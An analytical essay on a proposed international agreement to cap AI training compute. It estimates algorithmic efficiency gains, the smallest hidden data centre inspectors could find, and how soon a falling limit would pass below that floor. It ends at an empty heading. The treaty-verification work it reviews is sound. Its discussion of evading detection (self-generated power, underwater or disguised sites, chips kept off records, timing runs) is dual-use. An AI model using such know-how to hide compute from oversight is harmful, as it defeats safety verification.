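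Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 article from a research organisation, uses the first version of the paper to estimate the effect. With compute growing as it actually did, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, or 3.5× a year, doubling about every 7 months. If compute had been held at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, or 1.9× a year, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of that smaller gain comes from the transformer. In the revised paper, the improvements since 2017 that don't depend on scale total 2.6× over six years, or less than 1.2× a year.

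Forethought concludes that a hard cap on training runs would work better than MIRI assumed, so the case for banning research is weaker. This is a good objection to MIRI's argument, which relies on Ho and colleagues' figure of 3× a year. But MIRI's ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, a million times the level in Forethought's calculation, so scale-dependent methods could still bring large gains below it. Two studies that Forethought cites suggest that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, make training 7× more efficient at 10^22 FLOP or 20× at 10^20. A violator could get most of those gains while staying well below the ban's threshold.

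Nobody has comparable measurements for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably depends on scale, because a model has to solve some problems by chance before training can reward its successes, and small models plateau early. Millidge (2025) similarly says in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that this kind of training became practical once the underlying language models were good enough to succeed some of the time. Under an agreement, however, a violator could download a strong existing model and start from there.

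### Better data and distillation

Gains from data may not shrink at small scale, and some may grow. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one openly published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. At the largest budget, six years of better data gave a gain of 12×, while six years of better recipes gave 3.7×. Together they improved efficiency about 15×, or 1.57× a year. This is less than the 44× that multiplying the separate gains would give, so here too the improvements overlapped.

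The data gains came from collecting and filtering web text more carefully. Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste on bad text, whereas a large model can learn from almost everything. Forethought cites a study that found filtering eventually becomes harmful as compute grows. If filtering does help small models most, a low threshold would push developers towards the scale at which it is most useful, but away from the scale at which the transformer is most useful.

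These experiments are also very hard to police. At the speed assumed in MIRI's draft, a single H100 performs 10^19 FLOP in under three hours. Filtering can improve a fixed stock of web text only up to a limit, but Patel and Han didn't test synthetic data, which might extend that limit.

Distillation avoids scale dependence for a different reason. The student doesn't have to rediscover what the teacher learned in a large run, so a small run can benefit from methods that only worked well at large scale. A cap would leave existing teachers available, so people could keep reproducing those models' capabilities with less compute, perhaps at close to the rates Scher measured, until they reached the limits of what a small model can hold. Distillation alone could not take them much beyond the best available teacher. A cap would therefore slow progress towards new capabilities more than it would slow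 the spread of existing ones.

### Research that needs few chips

A cap on training could also slow the search for better methods if researchers need large runs to find them. Josephson (2025) argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that researchers usually need such runs to find the advances that matter most. His team reviewed the history of language models and tested several techniques on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three techniques that help at any size gave a combined gain of about 3.5×. He contrasts them with "compute-dependent" advances, which help little or even hurt at small scale but can bring gains of 10–50× or more in large runs. One of his examples is multi-query attention, which saves memory. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models that had memory to spare, so its value became clear only later.

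DeepSeek-V3 is Josephson's main example of what better methods can do when hardware is scarce. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a less capable version of the H100, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million on H100s and performed no better. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), the research paper behind his essay, notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. Even if they are accurate, the comparison overstates how much DeepSeek reduced the number of operations. DeepSeek did part of its training with 8-bit numbers, which shortens training without reducing operations, and Llama had a reputation for using compute inefficiently. DeepSeek's run also used the equivalent of about 2,000 chips for two months. It is evidence that export controls don't stop a skilled company, but little evidence of what someone could discover with 16 chips.

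Josephson discusses an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who thinks developers can extrapolate from small experiments. Davidson points out that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few organisations do frontier training runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. If so, that helps the case for MIRI's draft, which would require a cluster of that size to be declared.

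Barnett (2025), who also worked on MIRI's draft, concludes in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that compute caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He catalogued 36 innovations used to pre-train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the total operations and hardware speed used to develop each one. Among innovations that took significant resources, these requirements doubled every year. But half of the 36 would still have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, or under a cap on total compute equal to what it took to train GPT-2.

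Innovations differ in value, so the half that needed little compute may have contributed much less than half of the gain. But a scale-dependent invention can still show a benefit in a small experiment. Gundlach and colleagues found that transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as LSTMs at tiny scale, and that the lead grew with compute. Their final experiments took three days on eight V100s, chips older and slower than the H100. Anyone who ran the same comparison in a hidden laboratory would have known that the transformer was worth pursuing. Josephson's worry applies to methods like multi-query attention, whose benefits are nearly invisible at small scale. A cap would probably delay those methods.

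### MIRI's restrictions on research

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues restricts research directly rather than relying on a cap to slow it. It covers work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, training methods that would let people avoid monitored facilities, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. A division of the agreement's technical body would sort restricted topics into "controlled" research, which governments must monitor, and "prohibited" research, which nobody may do, fund, teach or publish. Work on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

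The draft adds a list of approved techniques for any training run above 10^22 FLOP. Before such a run begins, inspectors check that its code uses only these techniques. The list can cover ways of selecting and generating data as well as model designs and optimizers, although a developer could still use an approved method to build a better dataset. An unfamiliar technique in the code would also be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

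Below 10^22 FLOP, enforcement has to rely on monitoring people instead of compute. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, track where they were employed, and place auditors in organisations whose work was hard to tell from forbidden research. Whistleblowers could receive money and asylum. Some of these researchers would lose their jobs because of the agreement, so Scher and colleagues suggest paying them to do other work. They cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful employment.

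Scher and colleagues think this is practical because few people can do the work. They counted 2,708 listed contributors to six leading models and estimated a total of around 5,000 across all top companies. Only hundreds may be critical to frontier development. One executive said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large compute budget. But top AI conferences draw about 70,000 people, and perhaps tens of millions know the technical basics. The smaller figures are for people who could lead a frontier project, and many more could test a new way to filter web text.

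### Objections to a research ban

Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that without restrictions, the compute needed for a given capability would keep falling until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous. They think monitoring those computers might be impossible, and would be wrong even if it were possible. They also fear another invention like the transformer, or an approach other than deep learning that needs far less compute. They hope the restrictions would have negligible effects outside AI, but concede that restrictions within AI might have to be fairly broad.

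Forethought's calculation weakens their first argument, because consumer computers would take much longer to become dangerous if efficiency doubled every 13 months instead of tripling every year. It doesn't affect their other arguments. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the past gains to one invention, so a long period of slow progress would be poor evidence that no similar invention was coming.

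It would also be hard to define what research is forbidden. Suppose a hospital's engineers design an optimizer that trains their image-recognition model with half the compute. Their purpose is legal, but the optimizer might work just as well on language models. The draft would have officials answer questions about such cases, redraw the boundary as the field changed, and provide a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. That is probably the best anyone could do, but every report would tell officials from rival governments about a useful method, and each might worry that another would exploit it in secret.

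Small secret projects are the hardest problem. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large effort with many researchers and chips, but admit that a few people with ordinary hardware could work on an alternative approach. They argue that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so banning publication and funding would prevent much of the research. I find this convincing for the open scientific community, where researchers build on one another's papers and anyone can use the results, but less so for a secret government programme, whose researchers would be obeying orders and could still read everything published before the ban.

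An authoritarian government could also use the monitoring of researchers to control them. Scher and colleagues respond that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more, and suggest narrow legal powers and international oversight as safeguards. Their comparison depends on their view that superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without an agreement. Someone who doubts that would see the agreement as a definite loss of freedom in exchange for protection against an uncertain danger.

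### AI systems as researchers

A ban on research by humans could fail if AI systems did the work instead. MIRI's draft aims to halt progress before AI can automate its own development, but lets people keep using the models that exist when it takes effect. Scher and colleagues recognise that this is a problem if those models can already do much of the research. Governments would then also have to control the use of AI. Interviews and employment records would be of little use against a small group running many copies of a downloaded model.

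Economists' models of such automation depend on a number r, the returns to research. If total research effort doubles, efficiency improves by a factor of 2^r. When r is above 1, AI researchers improve themselves quickly enough for progress to keep accelerating, and when it is below 1, the acceleration fades. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Ho thinks many are biased downward because they are based on efficiency improving by only 3× a year, but also biased upward because they count gains from larger training runs as the results of research.

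Ho is sure that automated research would speed up progress, but on balance he expects a shortage of compute to prevent a runaway acceleration. He still gives roughly a 15% chance to a gain of five orders of magnitude in a single year. Such a gain would reduce a 10^24 FLOP run to 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 could complete in less than three hours, and no agreement based on counting chips could work under those conditions.

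A compute cap would make that outcome less likely, because automated researchers need chips both to run and to do experiments. It would slow work on data least. Patel and Han relay AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that many past dataset improvements are the kind automated researchers could find by simple trial and error. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the opposite possibility, that AI systems would run short of the data they need to improve, and concludes that shortages would slow an acceleration without stopping it.

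### The efficiency factor under an agreement

Three of these calculations estimate yearly progress without the help of growing compute:

| Source | What it measures | Efficiency factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Changes since 2017 that don't depend on scale | just under 1.2 |
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and datasets, 2019–2025, up to 10^19 FLOP | 1.6 |
| Forethought | All pre-training methods, 2017–2025, at 10^18 FLOP | 1.9 |

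All three leave out post-training, where Anthropic's informal guess was 3× a year, and the first two consider only published methods. If post-training multiplied the yearly rates of 1.6× and 1.9× by between 1.3 and 3, the total would be roughly 2× to 6× a year. That range seems defensible for a capability no model has yet reached, under an agreement that capped compute but did not restrict research. For matching an existing model, 10× a year remains plausible while good teacher models are available.

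Research limits might reduce the range for new capabilities to between 1.2× and 3×. This is more a judgement than a measurement, since nobody has tried to suppress research in a field this large. The lower figure applies if governments mostly comply and only slow improvements in data continue. The upper figure applies if secret programmes keep finding new methods. Neither range accounts for AI systems that could do the research themselves. If violators had such systems, I don't think any upper limit would be defensible.

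A violator might also make a sudden gain at the start. Developers differ so much in efficiency that a violator could improve enormously by hiring engineers from one of the best companies, without inventing anything.

The difference between algorithmic progress of 1.2× and 3× a year matters a great deal because MIRI thinks an agreement may have to last for decades. A hundredfold margin would last a little over four years at 3× a year and 25 years at 1.2×.

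## The smallest hidden facility that monitoring can find

However slowly efficiency improves under an agreement, inspectors still have to find any facility that could be used to break it. The *detection floor* is the smallest undeclared facility that a given set of monitoring methods would reliably find. It depends on what inspectors can see and how hard the owner tries to hide the facility, so negotiators can't choose it the way they choose a detection target. If they set the target below the floor, inspectors can't reliably meet it.

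### Watching, tracking and searching

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a compute limit into three tasks: watching the chips in declared facilities, tracking new chips from the factory to a declared facility, and finding existing chips kept anywhere else. They argue that only the search for hidden chips becomes intractable as facilities get smaller.

They assume a very strict regime for declared chips. Every chip sits in a monitored building, with inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. If doubts remain, inspectors can have the chips or the whole building shut down. A lower limit brings more owners under supervision, but inspectors can still watch each chip and cut the power.

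The argument for tracking new chips is that few companies besides TSMC are involved in making them. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. In the worst case, governments could halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that a secret chip factory would become more feasible if a violator needed only simpler chips, but they expect the factory would still be larger and easier to find than the facility it supplied.

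A search has no such fallback, because nobody can shut down a building they haven't found. But if tracking kept all new chips out of hidden facilities once the agreement began, the search would have to succeed only once, at the start.

Koopmanschap and Barten are probably right about which task is hardest, but watching and tracking also get harder as the limit falls. At the speed assumed in MIRI's draft, a declared facility with 100,000 H100s performs 10^24 FLOP in 2.8 hours, or about 0.03% of a year's work. If the limit fell tenfold, a forbidden run would take 17 minutes, so inspectors would have to account for nearly everything the facility did. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think governments could verify compliance with rules on AI work in data centres within a few years, but this would take a serious effort to design and install special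 hardware, and a jointly verified data centre that could check sensitive information without revealing it.

Small losses of chips also matter more. The world has about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and if 0.1% of them disappeared on the way to buyers, they would fill about 200 facilities of 100 chips each. Koopmanschap and Barten leave gaming cards and ordinary processors out of their analysis, which is reasonable while a dangerous run needs thousands of specialised chips. If the limit fell far enough for consumer hardware to matter, there would still be few factories, but inspectors would have to track millions of buyers.

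### What a facility looks like from outside

Almost all the electricity a computing facility uses turns into heat, so outsiders can look for its power supply or cooling equipment. Both become less distinctive as the facility shrinks. The table's data centre counts come from a 2023 survey by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, which probably missed many Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves.

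| H100-equivalents | Power draw | Typical cooling | Similar sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 130 MW | Large cooling towers or chiller plants | The largest data centres and cryptocurrency mines, aluminium smelters |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | 335–1,325 data centres worldwide, plus factories and large campuses |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 335–30,000 data centres, plus hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
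| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000–30,000 data centres, plus millions of businesses |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives the figure of 130 MW for 100,000 H100s. Newer chips need less power for the same computing capacity. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* describes a site in Virginia with 88,000 H100-equivalents and 82 MW of computing equipment. Epoch AI could tell from satellite images that one building was already running, because the moving fans on its cooling towers left coloured streaks.

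Facilities of this size also need large transmission lines. Scher and colleagues note that even public satellite images show the lines that serve aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use comparable amounts of power. They suggest that inspectors could visit every smelter to make sure nobody had turned it into a data centre. Cryptocurrency mines are harder to distinguish by their electricity use, but there aren't many large ones. The American government has identified 137 in the United States, with an average capacity of 75 MW. Inspectors could check each one.

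A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch. Analysts can recognise it by its large amount of cooling equipment for such a small building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. There are several million smaller buildings, so that 3% is still more than a hundred thousand, but most of those have small rooftop units rather than the tall arrays that a 10 MW facility needs. In *Fluidstack Lake Mariner*, Epoch AI examined a site only somewhat larger, with 20,000 H100-equivalents and 16 MW, and could count 17 cooling units on the roof of a building whose shell was still under construction.

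Electricity records are less conclusive at this size. Unlike most commercial buildings, a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night. A utility would notice a steady 10 MW load, but paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals also have steady loads.

A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or beside the building. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have the same equipment, and central chillers serve 19% of American commercial floor space. Pilz and Heim's survey doesn't give the number of data centres at least this large, but it must lie between their counts of 335 sites above 10 MW and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Aerial photographs show more detail than satellite images, but the exterior still looks ordinary, and a government can refuse to let foreign aircraft fly over.

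A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre container. It needs only the kind of air-conditioning that 43% of American commercial buildings have, and it uses about as much electricity as a typical medium-sized business with a lot of refrigeration.

Satellites and electricity records could still narrow the search at these sizes, but they would leave far too many candidates. If they reduced a million buildings to the most suspicious 1%, inspectors would still have 10,000 sites to visit. MIRI's draft allows twenty challenge inspections a year, so foreign inspectors would need 500 years. Domestic police could finish much sooner if their government wanted them to.

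### The evidence for a floor at 10,000

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a program in 2025 that finds data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every test site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). They estimate from this result that satellites reliably find facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

Four sites are too few to show that satellites can't find small facilities. A program that found half of all small facilities would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many larger sites Clymer tested, which matters just as much. A program that finds 90% of large sites would find all of them in a test of ten about a third of the time, but would almost never find all of them in a test of a hundred.

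The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW (roughly 3,000 to 10,000 H100s), so the program might become reliable anywhere in that range. Clymer could only score the program on sites whose locations were already known, and facilities that nobody has found are probably harder to spot. Koopmanschap and Barten also give no false alarm rate, which would determine how many innocent buildings inspectors had to visit.

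They acknowledge most of this uncertainty. They think one public study shows that detection is possible at 10,000 H100-equivalents, but doesn't establish the smallest detectable size. Intelligence agencies may already be able to find smaller facilities.

Satellites can detect a facility only above a certain power level, and the computing that fits under that level grows as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement in performance per watt of about 1.6× a year. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW, and projects that it will have 904,000 and 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028. That would be 2.7 times as much computing per megawatt in about two years.

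If chips' energy efficiency improves 1.6× a year, a 10 MW facility with chips three years newer than the H100 would have the computing power of about 41,000 H100s. An agreement could prevent this by restricting the design of better chips, as MIRI's draft would, or by keeping them out of hidden facilities. Chips hidden before the agreement began would not become more efficient.

### What chip records can rule out

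Sales records can reveal a facility that nobody has seen. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the others to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

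This bound is weak. The million is a judgement, and the same paper elsewhere gives a range of hundreds of thousands to millions for chips without a known owner. Investigators may also know who owns a chip but not where it is. The facilities Epoch AI has mapped hold only 15% of the total, although it looked only for large ones. A government could move chips from a well-known company to a secret site without changing the sales records. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China.

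Better bookkeeping could lower the bound, but probably not to the sizes that a strict agreement requires. To rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 chips from records alone, investigators would have to account for 99.95% of the 20.2 million chips, or 99.9995% to rule out one of 100 chips. Some chips break, and even honest records will have a larger gap than that unless owners document what happened to every broken chip. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips and certify their destruction.

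### Inspections and human sources

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) groups ten methods by how much cooperation they need. A country can use satellites without asking anyone, but it needs permission to inspect a building in a suspected country, and some other methods work only if countries first agree on rules for AI chips. The need for cooperation is a particular problem for finding small facilities, because satellites are the first method to stop working as facilities get smaller.

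Scher and colleagues point out that inspectors who enter a data centre will know at once what it is. The hard part is choosing which building to inspect. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies supplying specialised data-centre components could help, since a hidden facility needs more than chips. They also suggest adopting a practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check a plant against its design information. A similar check could confirm that a declared data centre has no hidden rooms. Baker and colleagues concede that a well-hidden facility whose operators were good at keeping secrets would be hard to find with any of these methods.

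Scher and colleagues rate how useful each method is for clusters of different sizes. They agree with Koopmanschap and Barten about satellites, which they rate very useful at 10,000 H100-equivalents, somewhat useful at 1,000 and no use at 100. But they are more hopeful about finding small clusters because they expect other methods to work where satellites don't. They rate inspections very useful down to 100 H100-equivalents and somewhat useful at 16.

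Many of those other methods depend on a government that wants to find the chips. It can require owners to report their clusters, pay them to hand over chips, and send undercover officers to catch illegal dealers. Scher and colleagues rate all of these very useful for finding domestic clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents. When countries check on each other, they can't use undercover operations because these would violate sovereignty, and a cheating government won't report its own facility truthfully. That leaves mainly supply-chain records, black-market monitoring and whistleblowers.

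Scher and colleagues consider whistleblowers very useful to foreign governments at every facility size down to 16 H100-equivalents, which seems too optimistic. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. If each person who knows about a facility independently has a 2% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is 98% with 200 people but only 18% with ten. A government can also choose those ten for their loyalty.

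Scher and colleagues argue that even a carefully compartmentalised state project involves many people. They also expect governments to sign such an agreement only when fear of AI is widespread, which would make people more willing to come forward. These are good reasons to expect leaks from a large project, but much weaker reasons to expect them from ten people with a container of chips.

Scher and Thiergart rate human sources, including spies, leaks and interviews, as highly feasible and think governments could use them within a year. This is plausible, since intelligence agencies already do such work, but the rating doesn't measure how often a source would turn up in time.

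An article in War on the Rocks argues that closer inspection, while giving more assurance, may also reveal strategically valuable information, and that efforts to limit what it reveals leave some uncertainty. To search for facilities of 100 chips, foreign inspectors would have to enter warehouses, hospitals and defence contractors' buildings, and governments would probably refuse such access long before the inspectors had seen enough of them.

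### Deliberate concealment

The owner of an undeclared facility may have ignored the rules without trying to hide it, in which case the facility still buys electricity from the local utility and has its cooling equipment in the usual place. An owner who is trying to hide can remove some of these clues, for instance by generating the facility's own power so that it doesn't appear in the utility's records. Underground sites are also hard to identify, because methods that detect digging may not distinguish a data centre from other construction.

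Koopmanschap and Barten think it is impossible to rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be hard to hide. Concealment could therefore raise the size of the smallest facility that monitoring can find about tenfold. They warn that this part of their analysis is very uncertain because few people have studied the subject.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026), one of the few detailed studies, examines whether a state could secretly train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. The running facility's heat would rarely be visible from above, and listening for it would work only slightly better. Construction would be much easier to detect. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which takes skills similar to those needed for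 the facility, and the world has about 60 cable-laying ships, whose movements others can usually track.

The facility would also be hard to run. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected interruptions occurred about every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour, and many repairs have to be done by hand. Teague and colleagues conclude that only a rich state could do this, at great cost, and that an underground or disguised site on land is more likely.

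If construction is the easiest stage to detect, the smallest hidden facility that monitoring can find depends partly on when monitoring begins. Governments that start watching years before an agreement may see a large facility being built, while inspectors who arrive afterwards have to find one that is already finished.

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree to slow AI development. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the group's estimate that a Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. *Introducing Plan A* reports a similar estimate from the group, that authorities could track down 98.5% of existing chips.

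Between 0.1% and 1.4% of the present 20.2 million chips would be about 20,000 to 280,000 chips. The group's median for the secret project is much higher, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, because the scenario assumes that the world will have many more chips by then. That figure doesn't account for the considerable chance that somebody would discover the project. The project would need about 650 MW even at the efficiency that Epoch AI projects for Google's Omaha site in 2028. China could divide the chips among several sites, although MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers it highly unlikely that a violator could keep such an operation secret.

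The estimate also requires unambiguous evidence for a facility to count as detected. The United States might demand an inspection much earlier, on suspicion alone, so the smallest facility that monitoring can find in practice could be smaller than estimated. The AI Futures Project says that its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains very uncertain.

The floor therefore depends mostly on who is hiding the chips. If a private owner is hiding them from a government that wants to enforce the agreement, police can combine sales records, electricity bills, informants and as many inspections as they need. A floor of a few hundred H100-equivalents then seems achievable, though that is still well above the 16 that MIRI's draft allows. For an undeclared facility abroad that nobody has tried to disguise, 10,000 is a reasonable estimate, and better image analysis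 might lower it to about 3,000. If a government is hiding the facility, 100,000 is a prudent assumption.

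## When a falling threshold passes below what can be detected

Scher and colleagues argue that if algorithmic research continues, monitoring large clusters will eventually stop working. Their argument has three premises:

1. The training compute needed for a dangerous capability falls by a factor of g each year.
2. The smallest cluster that inspectors must monitor shrinks by the same factor.
3. Inspectors cannot find very small clusters.

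It follows that a violator will one day be able to train a dangerous model in a facility nobody can find. *The Closing Window* makes the same argument, noting that compute limits would be useless if, for example, a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but "eventually" could mean next year or fifty years from now. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how well enforcement works at several facility sizes, but they don't estimate when a falling limit would reach each size. A short calculation is enough to give a rough date.

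### The crossing time

If a capability takes C0 FLOP today, then after t years it takes

C(t) = C0 / g^t

Let F be the training compute that a facility at the detection floor can perform in one run. Monitoring can no longer be relied on to prevent the capability once C(t) has fallen to F, which happens after

t = ln(C0 / F) / ln g

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. For an undisguised facility abroad, the floor is about 10,000 H100s. At the speed assumed in MIRI's draft, with 8-bit numbers and 50% utilization, those chips perform about 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days.

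Nobody knows C0 for a dangerous capability. Suppose it is 10^27 FLOP, the level at which *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would ban training. That is 13 times F, so at g = 3 the requirement falls to F in 2.3 years. The table gives the crossing time in years for this floor and two others.

| Detection floor | F in 90 days | g = 1.2 | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 20 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
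| 300 H100s (private owner, government enforcing the agreement) | 2.3 × 10^24 | 33 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 H100s (undisguised facility abroad) | 7.7 × 10^25 | 14 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 100,000 H100s (facility hidden by a government) | 7.7 × 10^26 | 1.4 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The violator's identity matters as much as the rate of progress. At g = 3, private violators in a country whose government enforces the rules could not reach the capability undetected for more than five years, while a government able to hide 100,000 H100s could start the run within three months.

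The choice of C0 also has a large effect. Each factor of ten in C0 adds or removes 2.1 years at g = 3, and one year at g = 10. If the capability took only 10^25 FLOP, a facility of 10,000 H100s could train the model today in 12 days. *The Closing Window* warns that governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. This could happen even if they measured g and F perfectly, because a wrong guess at C0 could put their estimate out by years.

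### How steadily the requirement falls

The formula assumes a constant g, but under an agreement, progress towards a new capability might start between 1.2× and 6× a year and then slow down.

If algorithmic progress slows, the threshold may never fall below what inspectors can detect. Suppose progress begins at threefold a year, and its rate on a logarithmic scale halves every two years. The compute requirement would never fall more than 24-fold in total. Inspectors who could find only facilities above 10,000 H100s would still fail, but after 4.8 years instead of 2.3. Inspectors who could find facilities of 3,000 H100s would never fail, because a violator with fewer chips than that would need a 43-fold reduction.

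A sudden discovery would have the opposite effect. If a gain as large as the transformer's 7.2× came on the day the agreement began, it would shrink the thirteenfold gap to about 1.8-fold, and ordinary progress at g = 3 would close the rest in about six months.

The first premise therefore describes the past decade well but is an uncertain forecast. Someone can accept it for the next five years without believing that a graphics card will ever be enough.

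### Run length and facility size

Scher and colleagues say that the clusters inspectors must monitor shrink exactly as fast as the required compute, which is true if every violator trains for the same length of time. Performing 10^27 FLOP in 90 days takes about 130,000 H100s. After two years of progress, reaching the same capability in 90 days would take about 14,000 H100s at g = 3, or 1,300 at g = 10.

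A patient violator needs fewer chips, but patience has a limit when methods are improving. Suppose a run would take L years with today's methods. An owner who waits t years before starting will finish after

t + L / g^t

years. If L is long enough for waiting to help at all, the total is smallest when the run itself lasts 1/ln g years. That is about 11 months at g = 3, five months at g = 10 and three months at g = 60. Anyone who starts a longer run will finish later than a rival who waits for better methods, unless they can adopt those methods partway through.

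MIRI thinks somebody might notice a two-year training run of 10^24 FLOP on 16 H100s. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year (g = 3), however, the owner could finish sooner by waiting almost nine months and then training for 11. The model would be ready in under 20 months, and the chips would run for only about half of that time.

In the 10^27 example, an owner of 10,000 H100s willing to train for 11 months could start after 1.1 years instead of 2.3 and finish about six months earlier than with a 90-day run. At g = 10, the best run length brings completion forward by only three weeks.

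Long runs are a much greater problem if progress is slow. At g = 1.2, a one-year run would reduce the crossing time from 14 years to 6.4. If an agreement slows research, inspectors should therefore assume that violators may train for longer than 90 days.

### Why a limit of 10^24 FLOP depends on tracking chips

MIRI's ban starts at the amount of compute 130 H100s can perform in 90 days, but satellites reliably find only facilities about 77 times the size of such a cluster or larger. The limit is therefore far below what satellites can reliably detect from the first day, even before algorithms improve further. MIRI acknowledges that 100,000 chips performing 10^26 FLOP are much more noticeable than 1,000 chips performing 10^24, but it gave ease of monitoring little weight when it chose its limits.

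The draft still has some use. A hidden facility with 130 H100s could break the law, but if the dangerous capability takes 10^27 FLOP, the facility would have a thousandth of the compute it needed. The limit can fall below the detection floor years before the compute needed for the dangerous capability does. During those years, though, governments can't prove to one another that they are obeying the limit, and an agreement between rivals may collapse over suspected cheating even if the cheating is harmless.

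To enforce a limit this low, governments have to keep chips out of hidden facilities, because they can't count on finding them afterwards. As Koopmanschap and Barten argue, tracking each new chip from the factory is no harder when a violation takes fewer chips.

However, the number of chips that can safely go missing falls by the same factor g. In the 10^27 example, a violator needs 130,000 H100s today. After three years at g = 3, about 4,800 would be enough, or 0.024% of the world's current stock of 20.2 million frontier chips. At g = 10, the number would be 130. A tracking system that loses a small, constant share of chips would therefore become inadequate, though probably later than a satellite search would.

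Tracking new chips also does nothing about chips hidden before tracking began. New production may soon make the hidden chips a tiny share of the total, but Scher and colleagues point out that the risk comes from their absolute number. The third premise is right about searches for small facilities, but whether a violator can exploit that weakness depends on how many chips were hidden when the agreement took effect and how many escape tracking afterwards.

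### Newer chips behind the same power draw

The satellite floor is really a level of power use. If the newest chips reach hidden sites, the compute that fits below it grows each year by a factor h, about 1.6 on Scher and Thiergart's figure for performance per watt, and the crossing comes sooner:

t = ln(C0 / F) / (ln g + ln h)

If tracking works, hidden sites are left with their old chips, some of which will fail. Scher and colleagues say that AI chips typically last only a few years. The last column below assumes that a sixth of a facility's chips fail each year and that the owner can't replace them. Every figure is the number of years until the crossing in the 10^27 example, with a starting floor of 10,000 H100s and 90-day runs.

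| Efficiency factor | Newest chips reach hidden sites | Hidden sites keep old chips | Old chips gradually fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.9 | 14 | never |
| 3 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Keeping new chips out of hidden sites gains only months if algorithms improve threefold a year or faster, but a decade if they improve by 1.2× a year, because better hardware is then the larger threat. Governments that suppressed research but let new chips reach hidden sites would lose most of the benefit of doing so.

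The "never" in the table could easily be wrong. Owners often retire chips because newer ones are cheaper to run, and a violator who couldn't get newer chips would keep its old ones longer. A government preparing to cheat could also hide spare chips.

### Training spread over several sites

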